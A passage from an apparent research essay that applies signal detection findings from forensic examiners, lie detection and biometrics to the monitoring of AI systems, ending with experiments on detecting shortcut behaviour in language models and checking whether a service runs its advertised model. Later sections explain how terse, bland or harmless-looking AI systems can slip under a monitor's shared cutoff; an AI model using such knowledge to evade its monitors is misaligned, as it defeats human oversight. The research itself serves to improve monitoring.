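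Later research broadly agrees. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence describes a study of 123 people's signatures in which examiners tended to reach stronger and more reliable conclusions when the signatures were complex. *Complexity in genuine signatures versus forged signatures* found that simulated signatures typically had fewer turning points and intersections than genuine ones.

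In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024) gave 45 examiners from nine countries nine signature comparisons. The examiners did worst on simple signatures but best on those of medium complexity, so accuracy did not rise steadily with complexity. They outperformed laypeople on medium and complex signatures but not on simple ones, perhaps because simple signatures contained too little detail for them to apply their training. With only nine comparisons, though, a few unusual signatures could have produced this pattern.

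Judgments of a signature's complexity are also partly subjective. *Assessing the complexity of handwritten signatures* (Stern, Angel and colleagues, 2018) estimated a correlation of 0.67 between an examiner's first and second ratings of the same signatures. Agreement between different examiners was slightly lower.

### Error rates for handwriting

The largest test of handwriting examiners used longer samples and no signatures. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) assigned 100 comparisons to each of 86 practising examiners. In each comparison, the examiner compared a questioned sample, usually about half a page long, with one to five samples from a known writer. When the samples came from different writers, the researchers had chosen people with similar handwriting.

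Examiners could choose among five conclusions, and the last column below shows how strongly each conclusion favours one answer over the other.

| Conclusion | Same writer | Different writers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% | 17 for the same writer |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 for the same writer |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | 1.7 for different writers |
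| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% | 23 for different writers |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% | 27 for different writers |

A definite "not written" was therefore barely stronger evidence than a "probably not". The ratios in the first two rows would probably be higher if the test used randomly chosen writers, because fewer of them would resemble each other.

A person's handwriting varies more than their fingerprints do, because writing is a learned movement that changes with mood, health, the pen and the surface. Examiners need enough known writing to learn how much a writer varies. In one set of comparisons, Hicklin and colleagues gave some examiners one page of known writing and others five, and those with five pages more often recognised when the known and questioned samples came from the same writer. Examiners also did better when the two samples contained the same text.

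Cutting the questioned sample from about 130 words to 45 had no statistically significant effect. This is some evidence that less writing does not always mean worse judgements, but each test of sample length was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even 45 words contain about 200 letters, far more than a signature.

Twins' writing misled examiners more than short samples did. Examiners wrongly attributed one twin's writing to the other in 8.7% of comparisons, compared with 2.5% for other pairs of writers. They made 23 false attributions for one pair of twins, and had rated the comparison "easy" or "very easy" in 19 of them. By contrast, examiners reached no conclusion in about half of the comparisons they rated "very difficult". An examiner can see that a sample is short or unclear and decline to reach a conclusion, but may have no warning that somebody else writes in almost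 the same way.

### Fingerprints and print quality

Fingers change much less than handwriting, but the marks they leave at a crime scene, called latent prints, are often smudged or incomplete. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners prints whose source the researchers know and record only the examiners' answers. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, ran the first large one, with 169 examiners who each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers found the pairs from different people by searching a database of more than 58 million people, so the two prints in many of these pairs looked similar.

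Examiners first saw the latent print alone and judged whether it had enough detail to be worth comparing. About 23% of all decisions ended there because the examiner judged the print to be of no value. Examiners then made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

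When prints had enough detail to rule a person out but too little to identify one, examiners more often called the comparison inconclusive, so they made no more false exclusions than on better prints. The pairs that caused most false exclusions were usually misleading, because distortion made the ridges seem to flow in a different direction. One latent print came from a twisting finger, and 13 of the 29 examiners who received it excluded the true source.

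In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues asked 170 examiners to mark the features they relied on in 22 pairs of prints each. Identifications differed from inconclusive decisions mainly in the number of matching minutiae (the points where a ridge ends or splits) and less in the clarity of the image.

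Hicklin and three co-authors ran a successor to the 2011 study in 2022, using prints from a newer and larger FBI database. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that participants did not know that only 20 of their 100 pairs matched. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports that the 156 examiners identified the source in 62.6% of matching pairs and wrongly excluded it in 4.2%. They called 17.5% inconclusive and judged the latent print of no value in another 15.8%. For pairs that did not match, the false identification rate was 0.2%, and one examiner made most of those errors. Overall, examiners reached no decision in roughly a third of comparisons.

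Neither of these reports breaks errors down by a measured score for print quality, but a study at the Houston Forensic Science Center did. The laboratory slipped 376 test prints into ordinary casework over two years, so examiners did not know which cases were tests. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) groups the results by a score from 0 to 100 that a computer program gave each image:

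| Quality score | Correct | Missed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 65 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| 45 to 65 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Below 45 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

Examiners made no false identifications at any level of quality. Misses were more common than in the other studies because examiners first searched a database for similar prints, and the correct source appeared among the top ten results only 41.7% of the time. When the search returned the correct source, examiners missed it only twice. Most misses therefore came from the automated search, which lists the closest candidates it can find even when the print has too little detail for a reliable search.

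### What "inconclusive" does

*How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) uses signal detection theory to explain "inconclusive" answers. Examiners who must choose between two answers use one criterion. If they may also abstain, they use two, and identify the source when the evidence falls above the upper one, exclude it when the evidence falls below the lower one, and give no conclusion in between.

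Suppose an examiner reaches a conclusion only when the evidence favours one answer by at least 7.4 to 1. The table compares traces with a d′ of 2 to traces with a quarter as many independent features, which reduces d′ to 1. The first three rows apply to same-source pairs, and the figures for different-source pairs mirror them.

| Outcome | Rich trace (d′ = 2) | Sparse trace (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
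| Correct conclusion | 50% | 7% |
| No conclusion | 48% | 93% |
| Wrong conclusion | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Wrong if the examiner must choose | 16% | 31% |

The careful examiner makes fewer errors on the sparse traces because the evidence is rarely strong enough to reach a conclusion. Forcing the examiner to choose shows how much weaker that evidence is.

These figures also show why scoring inconclusive decisions is contentious. The scoring method determines whether sparse evidence looks safer or more dangerous than rich evidence. As the evidence gets sparser, errors fall from 2.3% to 0.6% of all comparisons, but they rise from 4.4% to 8.5% of comparisons that reached a conclusion.

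In real tests, the error rate can depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test in which about 280 firearms examiners compared bullets with samples from a known gun. For three of the bullets, which came from another gun, examiners gave 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rate is 19% of all answers, 37% if inconclusive answers are left out, and 68% if they count as errors.

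A milder version of this dispute followed the handwriting study. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) argued that Hicklin and colleagues had in effect counted inconclusive decisions as correct by including them in the total. Without them, the false attribution rate rises from 3.1% to 3.6%. Kukucka also objected that the study counted only definite conclusions as errors. If incorrect "probably written" answers count too, the rate is about 9%. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) answered that the study's rates of correct conclusions did not count inconclusive decisions as correct, and that examiners mean different things by definite and probable opinions.

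Some researchers would count an inconclusive decision as an error if the trace contained enough information for a conclusion. This would discourage examiners from avoiding hard cases, but someone has to decide how much information is enough, and examiners often disagree about that. *A method for quantifying individual decision thresholds of latent print examiners* (Luby, 2023) reanalysed the 2011 fingerprint data with a model that separated the difficulty of each pair from the habits of each examiner. Most of the variation between examiners came from how readily they called a print worthless or a comparison inconclusive.

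Others would rather not reduce performance to error rates. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, describe a hypothetical method that always answers "inconclusive", so it never makes an error but is useless. They recommend reporting how often each answer occurs for matching and non-matching pairs, as the handwriting table above does. This seems best for research because readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

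Albright proposes removing the "inconclusive" option instead. Examiners would always choose between identification and exclusion and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale, which would let researchers draw a complete ROC curve. There is some evidence that examiners know more than an "inconclusive" answer reveals. In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, experts had limited time and could not answer "inconclusive", yet they made no errors on more than half of the print pairs.

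When an examiner makes a choice with low confidence, a court may remember the choice and forget the low confidence. In ordinary work, examiners often give no conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported no unsatisfactory results in blind tests at the Houston laboratory, but examiners gave no conclusion in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer.

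### How much text an attribution needs

Authorship attribution, working out who wrote a text from its style, offers a more direct test of sparse output because researchers can cut a text to any length. Many methods count common words such as "the" and "of", which writers use at different rates without thinking.

Suppose that "the" makes up 6% of one author's words and 5% of another's. In a text of 5,000 words, the expected counts are 300 and 250, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about 16, so the difference is about 3.1 standard deviations (d′ ≈ 3.1). In 500 words, the expected counts are 30 and 25, and d′ is about 1. In 50 words, it is about 0.3. Combining many words helps, but d′ for each word falls in the same way as the text gets shorter.

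The literary scholar Maciej Eder measured this effect in a 2015 article. He drew samples of different lengths from novels by known authors and checked how often a standard method picked the right author. For modern novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, he concluded that reliable attribution needed about 5,000 words and that results below 3,000 words were very poor. For Latin prose, about 2,500 words were enough.

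Eder also compared continuous passages with equally long samples of words picked at random from across a book. The random samples worked better, probably because neighbouring sentences share a topic and so partly repeat the same evidence. For a monitor, several short outputs from different tasks may therefore reveal more about a system than one long output on a single subject.

In a 2017 follow-up, Eder looked for the minimum length needed to identify the author of each book separately, instead of averaging over the whole collection. Some books needed fewer than 2,000 words and others needed many more. The minimum length therefore depends partly on the source, and an AI system with a distinctive style may be recognisable from outputs too short to identify another system.

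Other methods work with shorter texts, although accuracy still depends on length. In a 2021 study, Shunichi Ishihara tested likelihood ratios on Amazon reviews by more than 2,000 people. He used an error measure that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information. The error fell from 0.71 with 700 words to 0.45 with 1,400 and 0.31 with 2,100.

A program can also abstain. In 2011 Moshe Koppel, Jonathan Schler and Shlomo Argamon tried to match short blog extracts with thousands of possible authors. Their program repeated each comparison many times with different random subsets of features, and returned "don't know" unless the same author repeatedly ranked first. It left many extracts unattributed, but its attributions were usually right.

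### When a monitor cannot abstain

Many monitors have to answer yes or no, because an agent's action either goes ahead or does not. A careful forensic examiner can call sparse evidence inconclusive, but these monitors must still decide, so sparse evidence leads to more misses or more false alarms. With a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor catches 37% of harmful cases, as before. If terser output reduces d′ to 1, the operator can keep the false-alarm rate at 1% and catch only 9% of harmful cases, or keep catching 37% and flag 9% of harmless ones.

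Something similar seems to have happened in the bullet test. A committee of the firearms examiners' professional association interviewed several people who had made false identifications. Scurich and Albright report that some of them had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed.

Giving the monitor a third answer, such as holding the action until a person reviews it, avoids some of these errors but adds work. With the 7.4-to-1 standard in the example above, a monitor would refer about 4,800 of 10,000 cases for review when d′ is 2 and about 9,300 when d′ is 1. Few operators could review that many, so most would have to accept weaker evidence and more mistakes. A monitor that refers nearly everything would also look very accurate in a report that gave only its error rates.

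The balance between the two errors carries over less easily. Ulery and colleagues note that fingerprint examiners work in a culture that treats false identifications as more serious than false exclusions, which partly explains why they make so few false identifications. An operator who worries mainly about rare but severe harm might instead consider misses the more serious error, and would then receive many false alarms from a terse system.

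The examiners in these experiments had only the samples they received, but an operator can often wait for more output from a terse system or give it more tasks. Like pooling transcripts, this helps only if the misbehaviour continues.

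## Whether the difficulty lies in the source or the observer

If a monitor misses most of what an AI system does wrong, the system may be hard to read or the monitor may be poor at reading it. Researchers can separate these explanations by having many observers judge the same sources, then comparing how much the results vary across sources and across observers. Psychologists who study lying have done this on a large scale.

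### Liars and lie detectors

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some people (senders) make true and false statements, usually on video, and others (judges) say which are which. Judges are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In 2008 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis to measure how much senders differ from one another and how much judges do. After they removed the estimated effect of luck, the standard deviation in judges' accuracy was less than one percentage point. The best judges scored no higher than the luckiest of many equally skilled people would. Levine et al. (2021) put the standard deviation for senders in the same meta-analysis at about seven times that for judges.

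The table gives the reliability of the four qualities Bond and DePaulo measured, as reported in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018). Reliability is close to 1 if people keep their rank from one set of statements or judges to another, and close to 0 if their ranks are mostly due to luck.

| Quality | How researchers measure it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ability | Share of statements the judge gets right | 0.13 |
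| Judge's credulity | Share of statements the judge believes | 0.43 |
| Sender's detectability | Share of judges who are right about the sender | 0.67 |
| Sender's credibility | Share of judges who believe the sender | 0.75 |

Law and colleagues suspected that understanding the words might hide differences in judges' ability. They asked 123 English speakers who did not understand German to judge 12 people speaking it, and then ran a similar test with German judges. Neither study found meaningful differences in the judges' ability.

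Judges could all be equally poor at detecting lies because they share false beliefs about how liars behave, or because liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports meta-analyses that point mainly to the lack of strong behavioural cues. If so, better judges would be only slightly more accurate with the same videos.

Observers might gain a good deal from better access. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, investigate first and then check whether people's statements fit the known facts. The 54% figure mostly describes judgments of strangers in short recordings, which give observers little to check.

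### People who look honest

Some people seem honest whether or not they are. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, calls this quality demeanour. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine attributes it to a cluster of 11 behaviours and impressions, such as confidence and friendliness, that observers take in as a whole. Levine finds that demeanour has little to do with actual honesty.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls senders matched if they look as honest as they are. Smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers are mismatched, and most judges get them wrong. In five experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2011, the choice of matched or mismatched senders explained as much as 98% of the variance in accuracy. The researchers had selected the senders for their demeanour, so the figure shows how strong the effect can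 be but is little evidence of how common mismatched senders are.

A judge who believes an honest-looking person may be right without having detected anything, because the same judge would also have believed that person's lies. In signal detection terms, demeanour moves a sender's true and false statements along the suspicion scale by the same amount. This has the same effect as moving the criterion the other way, and it leaves d′ unchanged.

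The table applies this to four hypothetical AI systems. For the average system, harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1, harmful behaviour adds 2 units, and the monitor's cutoff allows 1% false alarms. The suspicious-looking system scores 1 unit higher on everything it does, and the two harmless-looking systems score 1 unit lower. One of these two is also bland, so its harmless scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

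| System | d′ | False alarms, shared cutoff | Hits, shared cutoff | Hits, own cutoff at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 2 | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| Average | 2 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| Looks harmless | 2 | 0.04% | 9% | 37% |
| Looks harmless and is bland | 4 | almost none | 0.4% | 95% |

A monitor with a shared cutoff misses almost all of the bland system's harmful actions, although they are the easiest of all to separate from a system's normal behaviour. They are very unusual for that system but look ordinary compared with what other systems do. A separate cutoff for the bland system would catch 95% of them.

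Comparing a system with its own baseline requires earlier records of behaviour known to be harmless, just as comparing a patient's creatinine with their own baseline requires earlier test results. A reviewer who reads one polite transcript from an unfamiliar system has no such records and will probably rely on a general sense of what looks suspicious.

Demeanour is a property of the source, and Levine reports that the appearance of honesty generalises across audiences and even cultures. But the loss that demeanour causes is not intrinsic in the sense defined earlier, because a better monitor with the same access would adjust its cutoff. Agreement among observers that a system looks harmless is therefore poor evidence about how hard that system is to monitor.

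### Transparent liars and transparent lies

Levine's explanation for the 54% is that a small share of people are such bad liars that nearly everyone catches them, while most other people lie well enough that judges can only guess.

A simple model shows that the share of transparent liars need not be large to produce the accuracy found in research. Suppose judges believe 65% of statements, whether true or false, but always catch the lies of transparent liars. If 12% of liars are transparent, judges will get 65% of truths and about 43% of lies right, which averages 54%. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) gives similar figures for the research as a whole, roughly 65% for truths and 40% for lies.

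Wright and colleagues measured d′ and the criterion separately for senders as well as judges, so that credibility would not distort their measure of detectability. Fifty-one people sat in small groups and took turns giving true or false opinions for about 20 seconds, with £50 prizes for the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. The senders' d′ averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Most senders received between 40 and 80 judgements, and with so few, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4, so the true spread among senders was probably smaller than 0.51.

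People took 4.6 seconds on average to begin a true statement and 6.5 seconds to begin a false one. Those with a smaller gap tended to be harder to detect. The trend was weak and could be due to chance, but one would expect it if detectability depends on how much lying changes a person's behaviour.

Levine et al. used a larger dataset in which 50 people each answered eight questions, four of them falsely, and judged everybody else's answers, producing 19,348 usable judgements. Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across judges and 8 across senders (the people answering). If every judgement were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each group, which would explain most of the spread among judges but little of the spread among senders.

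Those 8 points still do not show that some people are more transparent than others. Each sender's average was based on about 390 judgements, but of only eight answers. If the share of judges who were right varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 21 points, averages over eight answers would differ by nearly 8 points even if all senders were equally good liars.

Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message*, separated the effects of senders and messages for this reason. They used videos of 80 people each making four statements about people they liked or disliked, and collected more than 45,000 judgements. Messages explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, mostly because of whether they were true or false. Judges explained less than 0.01%, and senders did not differ detectably once the model accounted for the message.

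*Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing* (Young, 2023) reports that judges believed 71% of the true statements and 69% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.06. This result seriously challenges the idea of transparent liars, but it may not refute it. Young notes that the senders were all young adults, so they may have differed less in social skill than people in general do. A rare transparent liar could easily be missing from such a sample.

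Volz and colleagues found that the detectability of truths and the detectability of lies varied separately within senders, as the theory of demeanour predicts. Some senders were also slightly more believable overall than others. The evidence is therefore better for stable differences in credibility than in d′.

If ten monitors all miss the same harmful act on the same task, this shows that the act is hard to catch, but not that the system's other harmful acts would be. A researcher who tests an AI system on a handful of tasks could make the mistake of generalizing from one such act to the rest, which Volz and colleagues avoided.

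### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Engineers who build biometric systems, which identify people by their voices, faces or fingerprints, noticed long ago that a few people seem to cause most of the errors. In 1998 George Doddington and colleagues gave names to four kinds of speaker:

- Sheep are ordinary speakers, whom the system recognises well.
- Goats are hard to recognise, so the system often rejects them when they are who they say they are.
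- Lambs are easy to imitate, so the system often accepts other people as them.
- Wolves are good at passing for others, so the system often accepts them as somebody else.

An anomaly detector could have similar trouble with AI systems. The counterpart of a goat would be a system whose normal behaviour often triggers false alarms, and the counterpart of a lamb would be one whose baseline is so broad or so ordinary that much changed behaviour would still look normal.

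Doddington and colleagues tested for these classes using scores from an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To test for goats, they used the scores from comparing each speaker with that speaker's own stored voice model. If all speakers were equally easy to recognise, their average scores would differ no more than the variation within each speaker's scores would produce. An analysis of variance and a rank-based test both rejected the hypothesis that speakers were equally easy to recognise. Similar tests on comparisons between different speakers supported the existence of lambs and wolves.

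Such tests show that people differ under a given recognition system, but not whether the same people would be goats under another. In 2010 Neil Yager and Ted Dunstone looked for such classes of users in face, fingerprint, iris, speech and typing recognition. They concluded that membership depends on more than the person, including the matching algorithm, the quality of the data and how the system enrolled its users.

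Nicolaie Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues were more sceptical in a 2012 study. They ran 12 iris-recognition tests on one database, varying the size of the code that represented each iris, the method of encoding its texture and the rule for deciding on a match. The boundaries between classes changed with these settings. The researchers described the classes as fuzzy at best and argued that a person belongs to one only to some degree.

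The choice of recording can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In a 2010 study, Juliette Kahn and colleagues used the same speaker-recognition system throughout and changed only the excerpt of each person's speech it was trained on. On one collection of conversations, the equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, ranged from about 4% to 29%. A speaker who seems to be a "goat", someone the system often fails to recognise, may therefore have just had an unlucky enrolment recording.

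Some difficulties persist across algorithms. NIST has found that face-recognition programs generally fail to tell identical twins apart, and twins also misled the handwriting examiners described earlier. But the programs all have the same kind of access, through ordinary photographs, and a fingerprint scanner can usually tell the same twins apart.

### What drives errors in keystroke timing

A person's typing rhythm can also serve as a baseline. The detector learns how long a typist holds each key and pauses between keys, and raises an alarm if somebody else seems to be typing the password.

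Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion built a benchmark for such detectors by having 51 people type the same ten-character password 400 times each. In a 2010 study, they used it to find out which factors explain the detectors' errors, varying the algorithm, the amount of training data, the timing features, whether the detector kept updating its baseline, and how much practice impostors had with the password.

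They analysed the results with a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect of each choice, such as using more training data. The model also treats the typists as a sample from a larger population, so it can estimate how much error rates vary between typists after allowing for the other factors.

The algorithm, the amount of training and the use of updating all had strong effects. Impostor practice and the choice of features mattered little, which Killourhy and Maxion had not expected. Some typists were also substantially easier to distinguish from impostors than others. The model's predictions then held up on new data, a check that few studies of anomaly detection include.

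Here the source and the observer both mattered, unlike in lie detection, where judges hardly differ. This is not surprising, because human judges watching a video have much the same abilities, whereas detection algorithms can use different parts of the same data. The spread among observers in any study depends on which observers the researchers included, so a study with several nearly identical monitors would make the source look more important than it is.

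### When everybody gives the same result

A test can produce a dependable average and still be useless for ranking the people who take it. The psychologists Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner called this the reliability paradox in a 2018 article.

One of the seven tasks was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. Nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when word and ink match. Psychologists like such tasks because the effect appears in almost every experiment. It appears so consistently partly because people differ so little in how much they slow down.

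Hedge and colleagues gave people the tasks twice, about three weeks apart. Across the measures, reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most tasks, mainly because people differed little from one another and less because the measurements were unusually noisy.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance).

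Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 80 milliseconds on average, and the error in one person's score has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In a sample of 50 people, the results would be:

| | Task where people differ | Task where people are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 60 ms | 10 ms |
| Average effect divided by its standard error | 9 | 25 |
| Reliability for ranking people | 0.90 | 0.20 |

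A task on which people perform similarly gives much stronger evidence that an effect exists than a task on which they vary, but much weaker evidence about who shows it most. In lie detection, for example, Levine et al. point out that 54% accuracy is reliably above chance because judges vary so little, and for the same reason researchers cannot rank judges by ability.

Safety tests have this problem too when every AI system gives nearly the same answers. Suppose several systems pass about 98% of the items on a test, and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 200 items, chance adds an error of about one percentage point to each score, so the reliability is only 0.20 and a second set of items would rank the systems rather differently. Raising the reliability to 0.80 would take about 3,100 items.

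Low reliability also hides relationships. If the true correlation between a system's blandness and its score on this test were 0.6, a researcher who measured blandness perfectly would still expect a correlation of only about 0.27. With a dozen systems, that could easily be mistaken for no relationship. Harder items that spread out the systems' scores would help more than repeating easy ones.

Unlike similarity between systems, consistent behavior by one system across occasions reduces the error in its score, so researchers can rank it more accurately.

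### A design that could show intrinsic difficulty

In a fully crossed experiment, every monitor would review the same runs from every system, with harmless and harmful runs on many tasks. The researchers would calculate d′ for each pairing of system and monitor, or compare hit rates after setting a separate cutoff for each system to give the same false-alarm rate. Raw accuracy would be unsuitable because it would mix how detectable a system's harmful runs are with how suspicious the system looks whether or not it is misbehaving.

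The table gives hypothetical values of d′ for three systems under three monitors.

| System | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Systems B and C have the same average, but only B is harder than A by the same amount for every monitor. Much of C's difficulty comes from its pairing with Monitor 2, an effect statisticians call an interaction. An experiment with Monitor 2 alone would have found C by far the hardest system to monitor, while one with Monitor 1 alone would have found C easier than B.

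A statistical model can divide the variation in a full table into parts due to the system, the monitor, their interaction and the individual run. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (2024) recommends a model of this kind for lie detection, one that uses signal detection theory and allows for differences among both judges and senders. A large system effect on d′ with a small interaction would be evidence of intrinsic difficulty.

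The number of systems matters as much as the number of runs. Levine et al. concluded from 20,000 simulated experiments per design that studies with few senders risk idiosyncratic results, however many judges take part. Researchers who find a difference between two language models, such as Llama and Mistral, cannot attribute it to blandness or terseness, because the models also differ in many other ways. Adding monitors does not make up for too few runs, since ten monitors reading the same 100 transcripts all depend on how typical those transcripts are.

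The monitors should also differ as much as possible while having the same access. Several language models trained on similar text may share a blind spot, as the short-window versions of stide did in Tan and Maxion's tests. The system effect would then appear with every monitor in the experiment but disappear with a different kind of monitor. Testing a sample of monitors cannot prove that the best possible monitor would fail, though a single success would show that the difficulty was not absolute.

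Researchers can isolate the effect of the baseline by inserting the same harmful action into every system's record, as Maxion and Tan did with their artificial data. However, a bland system's own misbehaviour might be more muted than the inserted action. If each system produces its own harmful behaviour instead, the experiment allows for this, but a difference in d′ may then come from the baseline or from the size of the shift. Running both versions on the same systems and monitors would separate these two effects.

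## Experiments on detecting changes and anomalies in language models

Researchers have tried parts of the crossed design on language models, varying the model, the task, the detector or the questions. In some experiments, they looked for unusual cases in a single model's work. In others, they checked whether the model behind a service had changed, which gave them time to collect many answers before deciding.

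### A faulty rule in two models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer differently depending on the person's name included in each question. The models learned to answer correctly when given one of 16 names and to use an unreliable shortcut when given one of another 16. The training subjects included arithmetic, world geography and the sentiment of a text.

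They then fitted detectors to the models' activations on trusted examples, which were easy questions with four of the "honest" names. The test used hard questions and names the detectors had not seen, so the detectors had to flag the shortcut without also flagging honest answers just because the questions were harder.

The quantum entropy detector measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, giving extra weight to directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted cases do. Its mean AUROC was 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral. On a single task with bell-curve scores, those AUROCs would correspond to hit rates of about 12% and 43% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. All six other detectors with results for both models also did better on Mistral.

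The gap looks less general when the results are broken down by task. These AUROCs are averages over detectors, and the set of detectors was not exactly the same for the two models.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Populations of cities | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53 | 0.74 |
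| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In arithmetic, detectors found the shortcut about equally well in both models. Llama looks harder to monitor only on some of the other tasks, and it had not learned the shortcut properly on several of those. The paper gives two inconsistent lists of the tasks that Llama failed to learn. Both include science and hemispheres, but only one includes sentence implication. If a model behaves the same way whichever name it sees, there is no difference in behavior to detect, so a detector score near 0.5 is not a failure.

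To check for this, Johnston and colleagues swapped the name in each question and measured how far the model's preference shifted from the correct answer to the shortcut's answer. When detection rates on Llama were low, this shift was generally small. There were exceptions. Detectors rarely found the sentiment shortcut, even though models learned it well. Mistral barely learned the shortcut for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), but detectors found it easily.

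Of the non-arithmetic tasks in the table, Llama clearly learned the shortcut only for sentiment and populations. Sentiment was hard to monitor in both models. Populations show a large gap between the models, but that dataset has a flaw. Among the honest examples, the correct answer was "true" for every easy question and for none of the hard ones, so honest behaviour in the test differed sharply from the baseline. Mistral's detectors worked despite this flaw and Llama's did not, which may be a real difference between the models. But this is only one task, and nobody measured how much either model's normal behaviour varied, so the experiment can't link the gap to blandness.

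### Why detectors struggled with the same tasks

The detectors tended to perform worse on the same datasets. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of a detector based on distance from the trusted average had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours. The first detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts internal features never active in the trusted cases.

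This is weaker evidence than it seems that the difficulty lies in the source, because all three detectors start from the same activations and are close to being a single monitor. The correlation fell to 0.60 for a detector that instead estimates how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. That detector was worse on average, but it did modestly better than chance in a number of cases where the activation detectors did no better than guessing.

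Johnston and colleagues also calculated a measure of separation for each dataset and layer:

*S* = (distance between the average honest and average shortcut activations)² / total variance of the activations.

This is related to the square of d′, but applies to many dimensions. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. As in the theory, detection depended on the size of the shift relative to the spread. The main exception was the science dataset, where over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false", so the detectors had learned a baseline that no longer applied.

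The detectors also worked on questions where the shortcut happened to give the correct answer, with quantum entropy reaching an AUROC of 0.806 on Llama and 0.926 on Mistral. A monitor that saw only those answers could have done no better than chance. This supports the theoretical point that internal states can reveal information that is missing from outputs. However, the detectors may partly have been recognising the names, because detection became harder on most tasks when the researchers increased the number of names per character from one to 16.

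### Comparing batches of answers

A customer of an AI service cannot read the model's activations and has to work from its text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test for whether a service is running the model it advertises. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of that model, then compares the two sets.

Their preferred version counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* the service, the test statistic is

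average match within *P* + average match within *Q* − 2 × average match between *P* and *Q*.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree on 10 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree on 10, and an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree on 8. The statistic is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. It would be close to zero if the models were the same. The tester can compare the trusted copy with itself to measure how much the statistic varies by chance.

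With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median hit rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and a statistical watermark. The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
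| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

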